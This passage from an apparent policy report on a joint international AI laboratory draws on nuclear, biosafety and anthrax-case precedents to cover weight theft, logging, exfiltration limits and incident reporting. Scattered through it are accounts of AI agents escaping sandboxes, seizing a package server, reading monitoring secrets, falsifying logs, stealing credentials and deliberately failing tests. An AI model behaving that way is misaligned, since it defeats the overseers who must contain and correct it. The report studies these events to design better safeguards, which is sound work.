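Separation of duties divides a whole job among several people, rather than a single decision. One person approves access to the weights, another runs the storage system, and neither can edit the records of what they did. A thief then needs help from several departments. Staffing every department with people from several countries would prevent any one country from stalling the laboratory by withdrawing its staff, as it could if it ran a department alone.

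Access logs record who used which model, when, and how much data they moved. To stop a host or an administrator from rewriting these logs, the laboratory can send a copy of each entry to several member states as it is made. It can also give each entry a fingerprint, a short code computed from that entry and the fingerprint before it. Changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint, so two states can discover tampering by comparing only their latest fingerprints. These measures don't reveal events that the system never recorded, so members would also need to inspect the software that makes the entries.

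Members with rival national programmes would probably object that detailed logs expose their research. One solution is to let every member read the basic facts, such as times and quantities, and keep the contents of sessions sealed until an investigator needs them. Members could use the basic facts to notice someone copying files at night, but often couldn't tell from them that a permitted project had turned into an attack, so investigators must be able to unseal the contents without the suspected state's consent.

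Limits on outgoing data slow the theft of a model's weights because the files are so large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes. A thief could copy it in 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the whole site could send out only 20 gigabytes a day, the same theft would take at least 100 days, or 25 days if the thief compressed the weights to a quarter of their size. That limit would still allow more than 3 billion words of text a day, far more than researchers would normally need.

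The limit has to apply to the whole site, because a thief could otherwise divide the file among many accounts. It doesn't stop someone from carrying out a storage drive in a pocket, so guards would also have to control devices and repairs.

It also doesn't stop distillation, in which someone trains a model to imitate another model's answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic accuses several Chinese developers, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models. Distillation doesn't require access to the weights, and the answers leave through the same channel as ordinary work. A hundred million words of answers take up less than a gigabyte, so limiting each project's total use would work better against distillation than limiting the site's traffic.

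### After weights have been stolen

A developer can cancel a stolen key to its AI service, but it cannot disable stolen model weights, because the copy needs no connection to the laboratory and has no remote off switch. The monitoring and account closures that stopped GTG-1002 would not stop someone using the copy.

At the House Committee on Homeland Security hearing, Michael Coates, a former security chief at Twitter, warned that American companies could not put safeguards on models that China trained for itself. Graham, who also testified, expected attacks with such models to be harder to detect. Both were discussing chip exports, but a thief who runs a stolen model on private machines creates the same problem without having to train one.

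Finding only some of the copies doesn't help much. If a thief has made 20 copies and investigators have a 90% chance of finding each one, independently, the chance that they find them all is 12%. A government that promises to delete its copy can't prove that it has no others. The laboratory should still ask for deletion, because fewer copies mean fewer opportunities for another theft, but it should plan as though the model will remain in use.

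After taking the usual steps to secure their systems, staff have to establish what was stolen. An incomplete file may be of little use, and an encrypted file is harmless as long as the thief cannot get the key. Re-encrypting the laboratory's own copy with a new key doesn't protect the stolen copy, which still opens with the old one. If every part of the old key is secure, staff should re-encrypt their own files and then destroy the old key.

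If the thief has a usable copy, the laboratory has to work out what that copy can do without safeguards. Ordinary test results may be too low, because someone with the weights can train the model further. If the model had crossed a capability threshold for hacking, for instance, the owners of important software would need a warning within hours.

The laboratory also still has the original model, which is its main advantage. It can use the model to search widely used software for the flaws that the thief is likely to find, and help the owners fix them first. Many defenders are slow, however. Coates cited Verizon figures showing that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, while attackers began mass exploitation of known dangerous flaws in a median of five days. A warning on the first day would therefore be far more useful than a fuller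 one after a month's investigation.

Cloud companies could look for a stolen model running on their machines. Running a very large model for many users takes a lot of chips, which are easier to notice than a file. This would probably work better against criminals than against a state with its own data centres.

A stolen model gradually falls behind newer ones. If ability doubles every 120 days, the best models will be about eight times as capable after a year. Defenders with newer models may then be able to counter the stolen one, but it will be no less dangerous to a hospital that hasn't updated its software.

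The members may want to keep a theft quiet because they are embarrassed or hope to recover the files. The thief already knows about the theft, so secrecy mainly keeps potential victims from learning of it. A sensible rule would let the laboratory withhold how the theft happened while the same route could still be used, but not the fact that a dangerous model has been stolen.

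## Nuclear emergencies, from the plant's control room to the IAEA

Nuclear regulators have spent more than forty years working out what a plant must report, to whom and how fast. They wrote many of the rules after accidents in which someone reported too little or too late. An AI laboratory would have different hazards, but its staff would also have to judge a confusing situation quickly and then report bad news to several governments.

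### Automatic shutdown

A reactor makes heat by splitting atoms in a chain reaction, and control rods stop the reaction by absorbing the neutrons that sustain it. If sensors detect that a quantity such as power, pressure or temperature has passed a set limit, the protection system inserts the rods within seconds, without waiting for an operator. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the rods above the core, so the rods drop and shut the reactor down if the electricity fails.

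A shutdown is expensive, so designers also want to avoid false alarms. A common design has four sensors for each quantity and shuts the reactor down if any two show readings past the limit. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm in a given year and a 1% chance of missing a real danger. If the errors are independent, the chance of a false shutdown is about 0.06%, and the chance of missing a real danger is about four in a million. As with votes among member states, the advantage disappears if one cause disables all the sensors at once.

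A reactor still needs cooling after the chain reaction stops, because the radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, which melts the fuel if the cooling fails. This decay heat is about 6% of full power just after shutdown and roughly 0.5% a day later. In a reactor with a thermal power of 3,000 megawatts, 0.5% is 15 megawatts, enough to boil away about 20 tonnes of water an hour.

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the reactor shut down within seconds of a fault, but operators misread their instruments and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. They declared an emergency nearly three hours after the fault.

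An AI laboratory has an easier task in one respect, because a saved checkpoint does nothing until someone runs it. But stopping a run does not stop copies elsewhere, as OpenAI found after the Hugging Face attack, and it does not cancel passwords that agents have stolen.

### From an instrument reading to a declared emergency

An emergency action level is an observation that obliges a plant to declare a particular class of emergency. An example is a pressure reading above a set value in the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. *Emergency Action Levels*, a training manual from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that the declaration triggers a set response. Separate procedures tell operators how to bring the reactor under control.

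Most American plants use one of two industry schemes, which rely heavily on counting the barriers that have failed or are close to failing. The crew can do this before anyone knows what caused the damage. Three barriers keep the radioactive material in: the metal tubes around the fuel, the vessel and pipes of the cooling system, and the containment. If either of the first two has failed or is close to failing, the plant declares an alert. If any two have failed or are close to failing, it declares a site area emergency. It declares a general emergency if two have failed and the third has failed or may soon fail.

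Other action levels cover attacks, and the NRC's manual gives an example for each class. A credible threat against the site is an unusual event, and a large aircraft threatening the plant from less than 30 minutes away is an alert. An armed attack inside the protected area is a site area emergency. An attack is a general emergency if the attackers control equipment the staff need to keep the reactor safe.

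A laboratory could write a similar ladder for agents in a sandbox. The steps might be a message to another sandbox, a connection to the internet, a command on an outsider's server, and a copy of the agent on an outside machine. OpenAI's agents took the first three steps in two months, and apparently no one was required to stop the run at any of them.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has its own classes, in a safety standard called GSR Part 7. They largely match the American ones:

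| IAEA class | US class | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| General emergency | General emergency | Protection of the public beyond the site, such as shelter or evacuation |
| Site area emergency | Site area emergency | Protection of people on the site, and preparations nearby |
| Facility emergency | No exact counterpart | Protection of people at the facility and on the site only |
| Alert | Alert | Assessment, and more staff on hand |
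| No exact counterpart | Notification of unusual event | Closer attention to a possible loss of safety |

The IAEA has a further class for emergencies that can occur anywhere, such as the loss of a dangerous radioactive source. It published GSR Part 7 in 2015 and now plans to revise it, citing new reactor technologies and the Covid-19 pandemic, which showed how a disruption elsewhere can affect nuclear safety.

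### Fifteen minutes, fifteen minutes and an hour

*Appendix E to Part 50* of the Code of Federal Regulations requires American plants to be able to assess, classify and declare an emergency within 15 minutes, then notify state and local authorities within another 15. The public warning system is designed to finish the first alert about 15 minutes after officials learn that the situation is urgent. If each step takes the full time and officials decide at once, the warning reaches people near the plant about 45 minutes after the first sign of trouble.

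The plant must tell the NRC immediately after the local authorities, and at most one hour after declaring an emergency. This order makes sense because local officials can tell people to take shelter, while the regulator mostly gives technical support. A joint laboratory could likewise warn the owners of threatened computers before it briefs its governing board.

The first 15 minutes start when the indications become available to the operators, even if nobody reads the alarm, so a plant cannot extend the deadline by claiming to have recognised the emergency late. On 27 June 2026 a tool alerted OpenAI to its agents' control of a package server, and staff grasped the problem eight days later. Under the American nuclear rule, the 15 minutes would have run from the tool's alert, and staff would have missed the deadline.

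Appendix E also bars staff from treating the 15 minutes as a "grace period" in which to fix the plant and avoid declaring an emergency. They should start repairs at once, but they still have to declare the emergency. Otherwise a shift manager confident of a quick repair would have a reason to wait, and that confidence is least reliable when the plant is behaving strangely.

The shift manager in the control room makes the first declaration. As more staff arrive, responsibility for later classifications and notifications passes to a technical support centre and then to an emergency operations facility, which may be off-site. The operator must show that nobody on shift has other duties that would interfere with their emergency role. State and local governments agree to the initial action levels before the NRC approves them, and review them every year. The NRC can shut a reactor down if its owner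 doesn't fix serious defects in its emergency planning.

The eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* also requires plants to report many events that are not emergencies. The deadline is four hours for an unplanned automatic shutdown of a running reactor and eight hours for serious damage to a safety barrier. A plant that loses a significant part of its control room instruments also has eight hours to report it, even if nothing else is wrong. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read secrets belonging to the company's monitoring tool. A laboratory with a comparable rule would have had to report that even if nothing else had happened.

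During an event, the plant must immediately report any plant behaviour that its staff do not understand. This duty is unusual, because most organisations prefer to explain a problem before they mention it. AI developers would probably have to make such reports often. The rules also cover events discovered up to three years later, which would suit a laboratory that finds an old escape while searching its logs.

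In July 2026 the NRC proposed the largest changes to its licensing rules in decades. Under the proposal, plants of every type could use "performance-based" emergency planning, with planning zones that fit each design (NRC, 2026). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal would remove rigid rules and unnecessary conservatism. The announcement does not mention the 15-minute limits. Performance-based planning could suit a new kind of laboratory well, because nobody yet knows the right numbers to set, but it gives the operator more room to argue that its plan is good enough.

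### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, staff at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine were running a safety test on one of its four reactors. They had blocked some of the signals that would have shut it down automatically. At 01:23 they pressed the emergency shutdown button, which sent the control rods into the core. As the rods entered, their graphite tips briefly strengthened the chain reaction at the bottom of the core. Power surged and the reactor exploded within seconds.

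Soviet engineers had observed this flaw at another plant in 1983 but had not corrected it at Chernobyl. A laboratory should therefore test its shutdown procedure on the real system, in the states where staff might use it. For example, suddenly cutting network access might also cut off the monitors.

The plant's managers knew at once that there had been an accident, but not how severe it was. Most of the radiation meters at the plant could measure no more than about 3.6 roentgens an hour, but levels near the reactor were thousands of times higher. Managers passed the low readings to Moscow and reported that the reactor was intact. The authorities began to evacuate Pripyat, the nearby town of about 49,000 people, on the afternoon of 27 April, about 36 hours after the explosion.

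Other countries heard nothing about the accident. At about seven in the morning on 28 April, a worker at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, set off a radiation alarm. The staff first suspected a leak at their own plant and sent most people home. When they found none, they worked out from the mixture of radioactive substances and the wind direction that the source was a Soviet reactor. Soviet officials told Swedish diplomats that they knew of no accident. At nine that evening, Moscow time, Soviet television announced it in a few sentences.

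The announcement came almost 68 hours after the explosion and about 12 hours after the alarm at Forsmark. The delay did harm because some precautions work only if people take them early. Stable iodine tablets protect the thyroid mainly when taken before exposure or within hours of it. Poland relied on its own measurements and began handing out iodine on 29 April, eventually to more than ten million children. In Ukraine, Belarus and Russia, many children went on drinking contaminated milk, and several thousand people who were young at the time later developed thyroid cancer.

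Hugging Face played a similar part in July 2026, when it reported an attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The Soviet government, by contrast, knew that its reactor was damaged and kept quiet. A notification rule addresses that kind of secrecy, but it doesn't help when an operator is unaware of the problem, which is why the American rules begin with instruments and action levels.

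### What the two conventions require

States adopted two treaties in Vienna on 26 September 1986, five months to the day after the Chernobyl accident. The first, the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1986), came into force a month later because it needed the consent of only three states, and Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway gave theirs on the first day. It has 136 parties, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's page on the convention.

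The duty to notify applies when radioactive material escapes or is likely to escape in an accident, the release has crossed or could cross an international border, and it could matter for radiological safety in another state. The state where the accident happened must then "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the states that are or may be affected of the accident and its nature, time and place. It may notify those states directly or through the IAEA, which passes the notice on.

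The state must also promptly send whatever it knows that could help the others limit the harm. Under the convention, this includes the cause and likely course of the accident, the size and content of the release, weather forecasts, measurements, and the protective steps the state has taken or plans to take. The convention requires only data "as then available", so a state has no excuse to wait for a full account. Every state must name a contact point staffed at all hours.

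The convention leaves out a good deal:

- It gives no deadline in hours. A state that waited three days would surely be in breach, but one that waited six hours could argue that it was still checking the facts.
- The state itself judges whether the accident meets the conditions. The IAEA has no right under the convention to enter the plant and look.
- Accidents with nuclear weapons are outside the list of facilities and activities. States "may" report other accidents, and the five main nuclear powers said in 1986 that they would.
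- An accident whose effects stay inside one country creates no duty, and neither does a near miss.
- It does not require a state to warn its own population.
- It has no penalties. Disputes can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state can opt out of both when it joins.

Governments probably accepted these gaps so that they could act quickly. They agreed on the text within months, and a treaty with inspections and penalties might have taken years. The founders of a joint laboratory could commit to more, since they would be negotiating about one site that they own together.

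International organisations can join as well as states, if their members have given them authority in the field. Euratom, the Food and Agriculture Organization, the World Health Organization and the World Meteorological Organization have done so. An international AI laboratory might be immune from national reporting rules. One way to address this would be to let the laboratory itself join a treaty on AI accidents, so that it would have its own duty to notify outside states.

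Under the second treaty, a state that needs help may ask any other party, or the IAEA, whether or not the accident began on its territory. According to the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, parties must tell the agency which experts, equipment and materials they could offer. When a request comes, each state decides whether it can help, how much and on what terms. The requesting state normally directs the work on its own territory. In the text published in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (2019), the parties request only that the IAEA use its "best endeavours" to support this cooperation.

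The NEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* lists 131 parties. The promise of assistance is weak, but the list of available help is useful because it tells a government in trouble whom to call. Soon after the attack, Hugging Face had to find a model that could analyse it. A comparable list for AI might include laboratories with investigators to spare, cloud companies that can search for a runaway agent, and people in each country who can authorise a shutdown.

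### The IAEA's emergency centre and its exercises

The IAEA set up its Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna in 2005. Duty officers are on call day and night. National contact points send reports through a protected website called the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE). The centre checks each report with the sender, then shares it with the other contact points. If the centre hears of an accident from the news or a third country, it asks the government concerned to confirm or deny it.

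In an emergency, the IAEA mainly relays messages, although people who want an IAEA for AI often have its inspectors in mind. Checking who sent a report matters because a forged one could start an evacuation. American nuclear plants likewise need a way for local authorities to confirm that a message is genuine. An AI laboratory would need this even more, since AI agents have already falsified records and stolen credentials, and one that controlled the laboratory's network could send a false all-clear. A telephone line separate from the network and a password agreed in person would be cheap protection.

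The IAEA tests these arrangements in three sizes of exercise, called ConvEx. The smallest check whether contact points answer. The largest, ConvEx-3, take place every three to five years and simulate a whole accident. Romania hosted the first in 2005, followed by Mexico, Morocco, Hungary and the United Arab Emirates, according to UNDEF's *Emergencias nucleares, inscripción para el ejercicio ConvEx-3 2025*.

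The latest exercise began on 24 June 2025 and simulated a severe accident at Romania's Cernavodă plant. More than 75 countries and 10 international organisations took part over 36 hours, according to the IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025). The NEA used it to test its part in a joint plan that international organisations have agreed in advance. According to Lithuania's regulator, VATESI (2025), the main aim was to let parties to the two conventions test their readiness for an accident with effects across borders.

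The IAEA called the exercise a success, which is encouraging, but the IAEA was also the organiser. Its *Strengthening Global Nuclear Emergency Preparedness* shows that participants had known the dates since registration opened. An announced exercise tests whether people can do their jobs once they are at their desks, but gives little evidence of how they would respond to an unexpected alert on a Saturday night. The most useful findings from such an exercise would be times, such as how long the slowest country took to acknowledge the first message and to choose its protective measures. A joint laboratory could collect these figures in short, unannounced drills and keep the large exercise for problems that require ministers to take part.

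### The seven-level scale

News reports about nuclear accidents usually cite the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, or INES, which the IAEA and the NEA introduced in 1990. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Experts rate an event by the radiation doses and releases outside the plant, the damage to barriers inside it, and the loss of safety layers. Because of the last criterion, an event that harmed nobody can reach level 3 if only luck or a single safeguard prevented an accident.

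The country where the event happened chooses the rating, and the IAEA publishes it. The scale helps journalists and the public compare a new event with a known one, such as Chernobyl, which experts rated level 7 in retrospect.

INES ratings do not direct the emergency response, and the scale's user manual warns against using them that way. The main reason is that a severe accident's rating depends on how much radioactive material has escaped, which experts may need weeks to estimate, while an emergency class depends on what the plant's instruments show now. An emergency class also accounts for what may happen next, while a rating describes what has already happened. A reactor that has lost its cooling but released nothing might therefore have a low provisional rating and still call for an evacuation.

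A joint laboratory would also want a public scale for rating events, since readers understand "loss of control" in very different ways. It should keep that scale separate from the criteria that trigger emergency action. If a high public rating automatically forced a halt, managers would have a strong reason to rate the event one level lower.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off the coast of Japan cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the power grid. The three reactors that were running shut down automatically, as designed, and emergency generators started and ran the cooling. About 50 minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami much higher than the plant's defences flooded most of the generators and much of the electrical equipment. Decay heat then melted the fuel in all three reactors over the next few days, and hydrogen explosions wrecked several buildings.

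**Loss of instruments.** The water also disabled the batteries for Units 1 and 2, so their control rooms lost most of their lights and gauges. An hour after the tsunami, the plant's owner, TEPCO, told the government that it could not confirm that cooling water was reaching the reactors. TEPCO treated this uncertainty as an emergency. OpenAI later acted on similar uncertainty when it could not rule out a dangerous ability in Astra. When a gauge at Unit 1 briefly came back, TEPCO withdrew the report for that reactor, but had to reinstate it after the gauge failed again.

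Workers carried batteries, some from cars, into the control rooms to power individual gauges. That evening a gauge at Unit 1 wrongly showed water above the fuel, which had probably begun to melt by then. The site's managers also believed for hours that an emergency cooling system at Unit 1 was working when it was doing almost nothing. A false reading like this is more dangerous than no reading, because people who have no reading assume the worst. The equivalent for an AI laboratory is a log that an agent has edited or a test that a model has deliberately failed.

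**Slow warnings.** TEPCO's report reached the government at 16:45. The government declared a nuclear emergency at 19:03. At 20:50, four hours after the report, the prefecture gave the first evacuation order, for people within two kilometres of the plant. The American goal is to alert the public about 15 minutes after officials learn that the situation is urgent. At 21:23 the national government extended the order to three kilometres. Japan's parliamentary investigation later found that only about a fifth of the residents of the plant's host town knew of the accident when that order was given.

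The evacuation zone grew to 10 kilometres the next morning and 20 kilometres that evening. Each extension was defensible given how little anyone knew, but the evacuation was dangerous. The parliamentary investigation counted at least 60 hospital patients and elderly people who died from the effects of the evacuation by the end of March. A laboratory should keep in mind that a false or excessive alarm can also kill people before it asks hospitals or power companies to disconnect their computers.

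During the Fukushima Daiichi accident in March 2011, several people thought they were in charge. The prime minister, Naoto Kan, flew to the plant on the morning of 12 March to press its manager, Masao Yoshida, to release steam from a reactor before it burst. That evening Yoshida's staff began to pump seawater into Unit 1. A TEPCO executive telephoned from the prime minister's office and told him to stop because the government had not yet approved the pumping. Yoshida told his superiors he would stop but quietly ordered his staff to continue, which most later accounts agree was the right decision.

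On 15 March Kan, believing that TEPCO wanted to abandon the plant, went to the company's headquarters and set up a joint command there. TEPCO said it had meant to withdraw only the staff it did not need. The official local command centre, five kilometres from the plant, had poor communications and lacked adequate radiation filters, and its staff had to leave the same day.

American rules partly address this problem by letting plant staff depart from their operating limits in an emergency if public safety requires it, provided they report the departure within an hour. A joint laboratory could adopt a similar rule for containment, so that the person on duty doesn't have to choose between disobeying a minister and letting an agent spread. The founders would also have to agree that a government's representative can ask for information but can't overrule a technical step in the first hours.

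Japan's regulator gave the Fukushima accident a provisional rating of 4, "accident with local consequences", on 12 March. By that evening the government was evacuating people up to 20 kilometres away. Within the first week, the head of the French regulator called it a level 6. Japan raised its rating to 5 on 18 March and to 7 on 12 April. Many people understandably thought this meant the accident was getting worse, although most of the release had happened in March. Chernobyl is also rated 7, the top level, but Japan estimated that Fukushima had released only about a tenth as much radioactive material.

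The ratings failed as a warning but did little harm to the response, because officials did not rely on them. Foreign governments also made their own judgements. On 16 March the United States advised its citizens to stay 80 kilometres away, four times the radius of Japan's evacuation zone, partly because American officials mistakenly believed that the pool of used fuel at Unit 4 had run dry. No instrument could show the water level.

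The IAEA learned of the danger at Fukushima quickly and its emergency centre worked around the clock, but it mostly passed on what Japan had confirmed. It had no authority over the plant and no mandate to publish its own forecast. Its director general, Yukiya Amano, flew to Tokyo a week after the earthquake to ask for better information. Other governments therefore had little independent analysis when they had to decide whether to move their citizens. The conventions had solved the problem of 1986, when a government withheld news of an accident, but at Fukushima the government itself did not know enough about what was happening.

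### What changed after 2011

In 2012 Japan replaced its nuclear regulator, which had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, with the much more independent Nuclear Regulation Authority. The law now stops the prime minister from overruling the Authority's technical judgements about a plant's safety in an emergency. Japan also adopted emergency action levels. When the state of a plant reaches a set level, people within about five kilometres are supposed to leave before any radiation is released, and officials no longer wait for a computer forecast of where it will go.

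The NRC ordered American plants in 2012 to prepare portable pumps and generators and to install reliable gauges in their pools of used fuel. These measures don't depend on correctly predicting the next disaster. A laboratory might similarly keep a separate set of computers for investigators, a copy of the logs outside the network, and a physical way to cut power that works when the software does not.

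In an action plan approved in September 2011, the IAEA's member states asked the agency to give governments and the public its own analysis during an emergency, along with likely scenarios. But they did not amend the two conventions, so "forthwith" still has no specific time limit, and the IAEA still depends on the information the affected government sends.

In September 2022 the IAEA began stationing experts at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, which Russian forces had occupied. The experts could report each loss of outside power directly to the agency, while Russia and Ukraine blamed each other for the attacks. Their access was incomplete because they needed the occupiers' consent to enter some parts of the site. Inspectors from an outside body could report on a joint AI laboratory in the same way during a dispute between its members, provided the founding treaty guaranteed them access to every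 room and log.

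## Escapes and theft from high-containment biology laboratories

A laboratory that works with dangerous viruses has to keep them in while its staff go in and out every day. Biologists have decades of experience with this, and the CIGI plan draws precedents from their strictest facilities. The record of these facilities includes several well-documented escapes and an apparent theft by an insider that led to five deaths. Many smaller accidents probably went unrecorded.

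### The layers of Biosafety Level 4

Biologists classify laboratories into four biosafety levels. Level 4, the highest, is for pathogens such as Ebola virus that cause life-threatening disease with little or no treatment or vaccine. Williams, Lewis and colleagues, in *Biosafety and Biosecurity*, count about 69 such laboratories in operation or under construction in 2022, up from only a few in the 1980s. Level 3 laboratories, which handle diseases such as tuberculosis, are much more common.

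The outermost layer of containment is the laboratory space. Florida State University's *BSL 4* describes a separate building or completely isolated zone with its own ventilation and waste systems. Builders seal the walls so that staff can fill a room with disinfectant gas. The inner and outer doors of an airlock can't open at the same time.

Fans keep the air pressure inside the laboratory lower than outside, so air flows in through any crack. Air leaving the laboratory passes through two filters in a row, each of which stops at least 99.97% of the particles that are hardest to catch. If the filters work independently, at most about nine in 100 million of these particles get through both.

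ABSA's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual* describes two ways to separate people from the pathogen. In a cabinet laboratory, staff work through gloves built into sealed cabinets. In a suit laboratory, they wear full-body suits with their own air supply. The air pressure is higher in the suit than in the room, so if the suit tears, air flows out and carries the pathogen away from the wearer.

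On the way out, suited staff take a chemical shower, remove their suits and then wash. Machines sterilise solid waste with steam, and a treatment plant disinfects liquid waste before it reaches the sewer.

The remaining safeguards depend on people. New staff work under supervision until they have shown they can follow the procedures. Someone checks the pressure gauges and the air supply before each day's work. A clinic stores blood samples taken while staff are healthy to compare with later ones, and staff must report any fever. They also rehearse leaving when a suit tears, the air supply fails or a colleague collapses. The laboratory has to decide in advance how much of the decontamination shower a rescuer may skip to save a life.

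Some of the worst failures involved filters and pipes, and had little to do with how scientists handled pathogens. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) reports that someone removed a clogged filter at a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and nobody replaced it. The plant's machines ran for several hours and blew anthrax over the neighbourhood, killing at least 68 people. In Britain in 2007, a faulty waste pipe at a level 4 site released foot-and-mouth virus, which infected livestock on nearby farms. Williams and colleagues put the cost at £47 million. An AI laboratory's equivalent of the waste pipe might be the package server through which OpenAI's agents left their sandboxes.

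### SARS in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) killed nearly 800 people before health officials stopped the outbreak in July 2003. Many laboratories kept the virus for research, and within a year it had infected staff in three cities.

**Singapore.** On 23 August 2003, a 27-year-old doctoral student studying West Nile virus handled a sample that also contained SARS virus. He developed a fever on the night of 26 August. According to the Singapore Ministry of Health's *The New Probable SARS Case* (2003), he saw a general practitioner the next day and went to Singapore General Hospital on 29 August. His chest X-ray was normal, and doctors diagnosed a viral fever and sent him home. The hospital admitted him on 3 September, and his SARS tests came back positive on 8 September.

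The ministry announced the case the next day. It quarantined 25 people at home, and both laboratories where the patient worked stopped their research. Nobody else caught the disease. He had stayed at home between medical visits, and hospital staff had isolated him and worn protective gear.

WHO's *SARS case in Singapore linked to accidental laboratory contamination* (2003) credits the hospital's surveillance with detecting the case rapidly. The doctors who admitted the patient deserve that credit, since he had no significant respiratory symptoms at the time. But he had handled the sample 16 days earlier, the hospital had already sent him home once, and his laboratory had not noticed anything wrong.

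Singapore notified the World Health Organization (WHO), which replied that the case did not meet its new definition of SARS. Two weeks later the WHO called it a SARS case. If Singapore had reported only illnesses that matched the definition, it would not have reported a real escape. An AI laboratory should also report events that worry its staff but don't fit the categories its founders wrote down.

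A 44-year-old military researcher in Taipei probably caught the virus on 5 December 2003. Taipei Times (2003) reports that he had handled laboratory equipment without protective gear. He had apparently opened a sealed chamber to clean up a spill. He flew to a conference in Singapore on 7 December, returned on 10 December and developed a fever that evening.

He then isolated himself at home, according to UN News' *WHO urges precautions in labs after worker in Taiwan, China, gets SARS*. This protected other people, but it meant that no doctor tested him for six days. He went to hospital on 16 December. A second laboratory repeated the positive test. Taiwan confirmed the case the next day, and health officials in Singapore and Hong Kong knew the same day. About 90 of his contacts went into quarantine, and none fell ill.

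**Beijing.** In the third escape, the infection spread to other people. A 26-year-old postgraduate student at the National Institute of Virology fell ill on 25 March 2004. Doctors in Beijing treated her for pneumonia, apparently without connecting it to her workplace, and she later went home to Anhui province. A nurse who had cared for her became ill on 5 April. The student's mother became ill three days later and died on 19 April.

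China announced the nurse's suspected infection on 22 April, four weeks after the student's first symptoms. Officials traced it to the student and found that a second researcher at the institute was also ill. They closed the institute, isolated the patients and put hundreds of contacts under observation. The outbreak ended in May with nine cases.

| | Singapore | Taipei | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
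| Biosafety level | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Probable exposure to detection | 16 days | 12 days | About a month or more |
| First fever to detection | 13 days | 7 days | 28 days |
| Who noticed | Hospital | Hospital, after he had isolated himself | Doctors treating a nurse |
| People infected | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Outsiders noticed all three escapes, as Hugging Face did with OpenAI's agents. Laboratories can help outsiders recognize an escape by giving each staff member a card to show doctors, listing the pathogens that person handles. The equivalent for an AI laboratory would be to publish an emergency contact and give companies under attack a list of the tests in progress.

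Fever checks are useful even though almost every alarm is false. If a laboratory has 200 staff who each get one fever a year, and one laboratory infection occurs every ten years, only one fever in 2,000 comes from a laboratory infection. The laboratory can still test every fever, because a swab takes minutes. False alarms about AI agents would be easier to tolerate if staff had a second test that quick, such as an automatic check of whether an agent has contacted any machine outside its sandbox.

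### Virus where nobody expected it

Dhawan and colleagues place the Singapore and Beijing laboratories at level 3 and the Taipei laboratory at level 4. The Singapore and Beijing escapes therefore provide almost no evidence about level 4 suits and filters, although people sometimes cite all three escapes as proof that maximum containment fails. In the Taipei case, the chamber seems to have held the virus until a person opened it.

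In Singapore, the student had no reason to think his sample contained SARS virus. The laboratory belonged to an institute for diseases carried by insects and similar animals, which had agreed to grow live SARS virus during the outbreak to help researchers develop tests, according to the Singapore Ministry of the Environment and National Environment Agency's *ENV/NEA Statement On Report Of The Review Panel* (2003). In Beijing, investigators concluded that staff had moved virus into an ordinary laboratory, believing it was dead.

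The US Army made a similar mistake for more than a decade. Its Dugway site in Utah irradiated anthrax spores to kill them and sent them to almost 200 laboratories, until a company in Maryland found live spores in 2015. One weakness was that staff tested only a small part of each batch. Testing 5% of a batch gives a 99% chance of finding a live spore if 100 have survived, but only a 40% chance if ten have.

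An AI laboratory would do something comparable if it trained a dangerous model to refuse harmful requests and then moved it to less secure computers. If the training only hid the dangerous ability, the model would be just as dangerous but less well protected. Someone other than the team that wants to move the model should test it first.

After the Singapore case, an 11-member panel inspected the country's three level 3 laboratories and found that their structures and practices varied widely, even though all three had the same rating. *The Review Panel On New SARS Case And Biosafety* (Singapore Ministry of Health, 2003) reports that the panel called for certification, regular audits, better training and a national law. Singapore passed such a law in 2005. A joint AI laboratory with data centres in several states would need the same inspectors to visit all of them.

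### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The first known letters were postmarked 18 September, and officials announced the first diagnosis 16 days later, on 4 October.

The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, concluding that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had acted alone. He had killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. Investigators had matched rare genetic variants in the spores from the letters to a flask in his care. They also pointed to his unusually long nights in the laboratory before the letters went out, and accused him of giving them a misleading sample.

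No court tested this evidence. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 2011 that the genetic evidence was consistent with the spores coming from the flask but could not alone prove their origin. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised how the FBI had validated its genetic tests. At least a hundred other people had access to spores from the flask, and some of Ivins' colleagues doubted that he could have prepared the powder unnoticed. The spores probably came from a biodefence laboratory, but the case against Ivins personally is weaker.

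Investigators spent years pursuing another scientist, Steven Hatfill, before they focused on Ivins. The government later cleared Hatfill and paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million. An AI laboratory that suspects an insider should consider the risk of accusing the wrong person before it names anyone.

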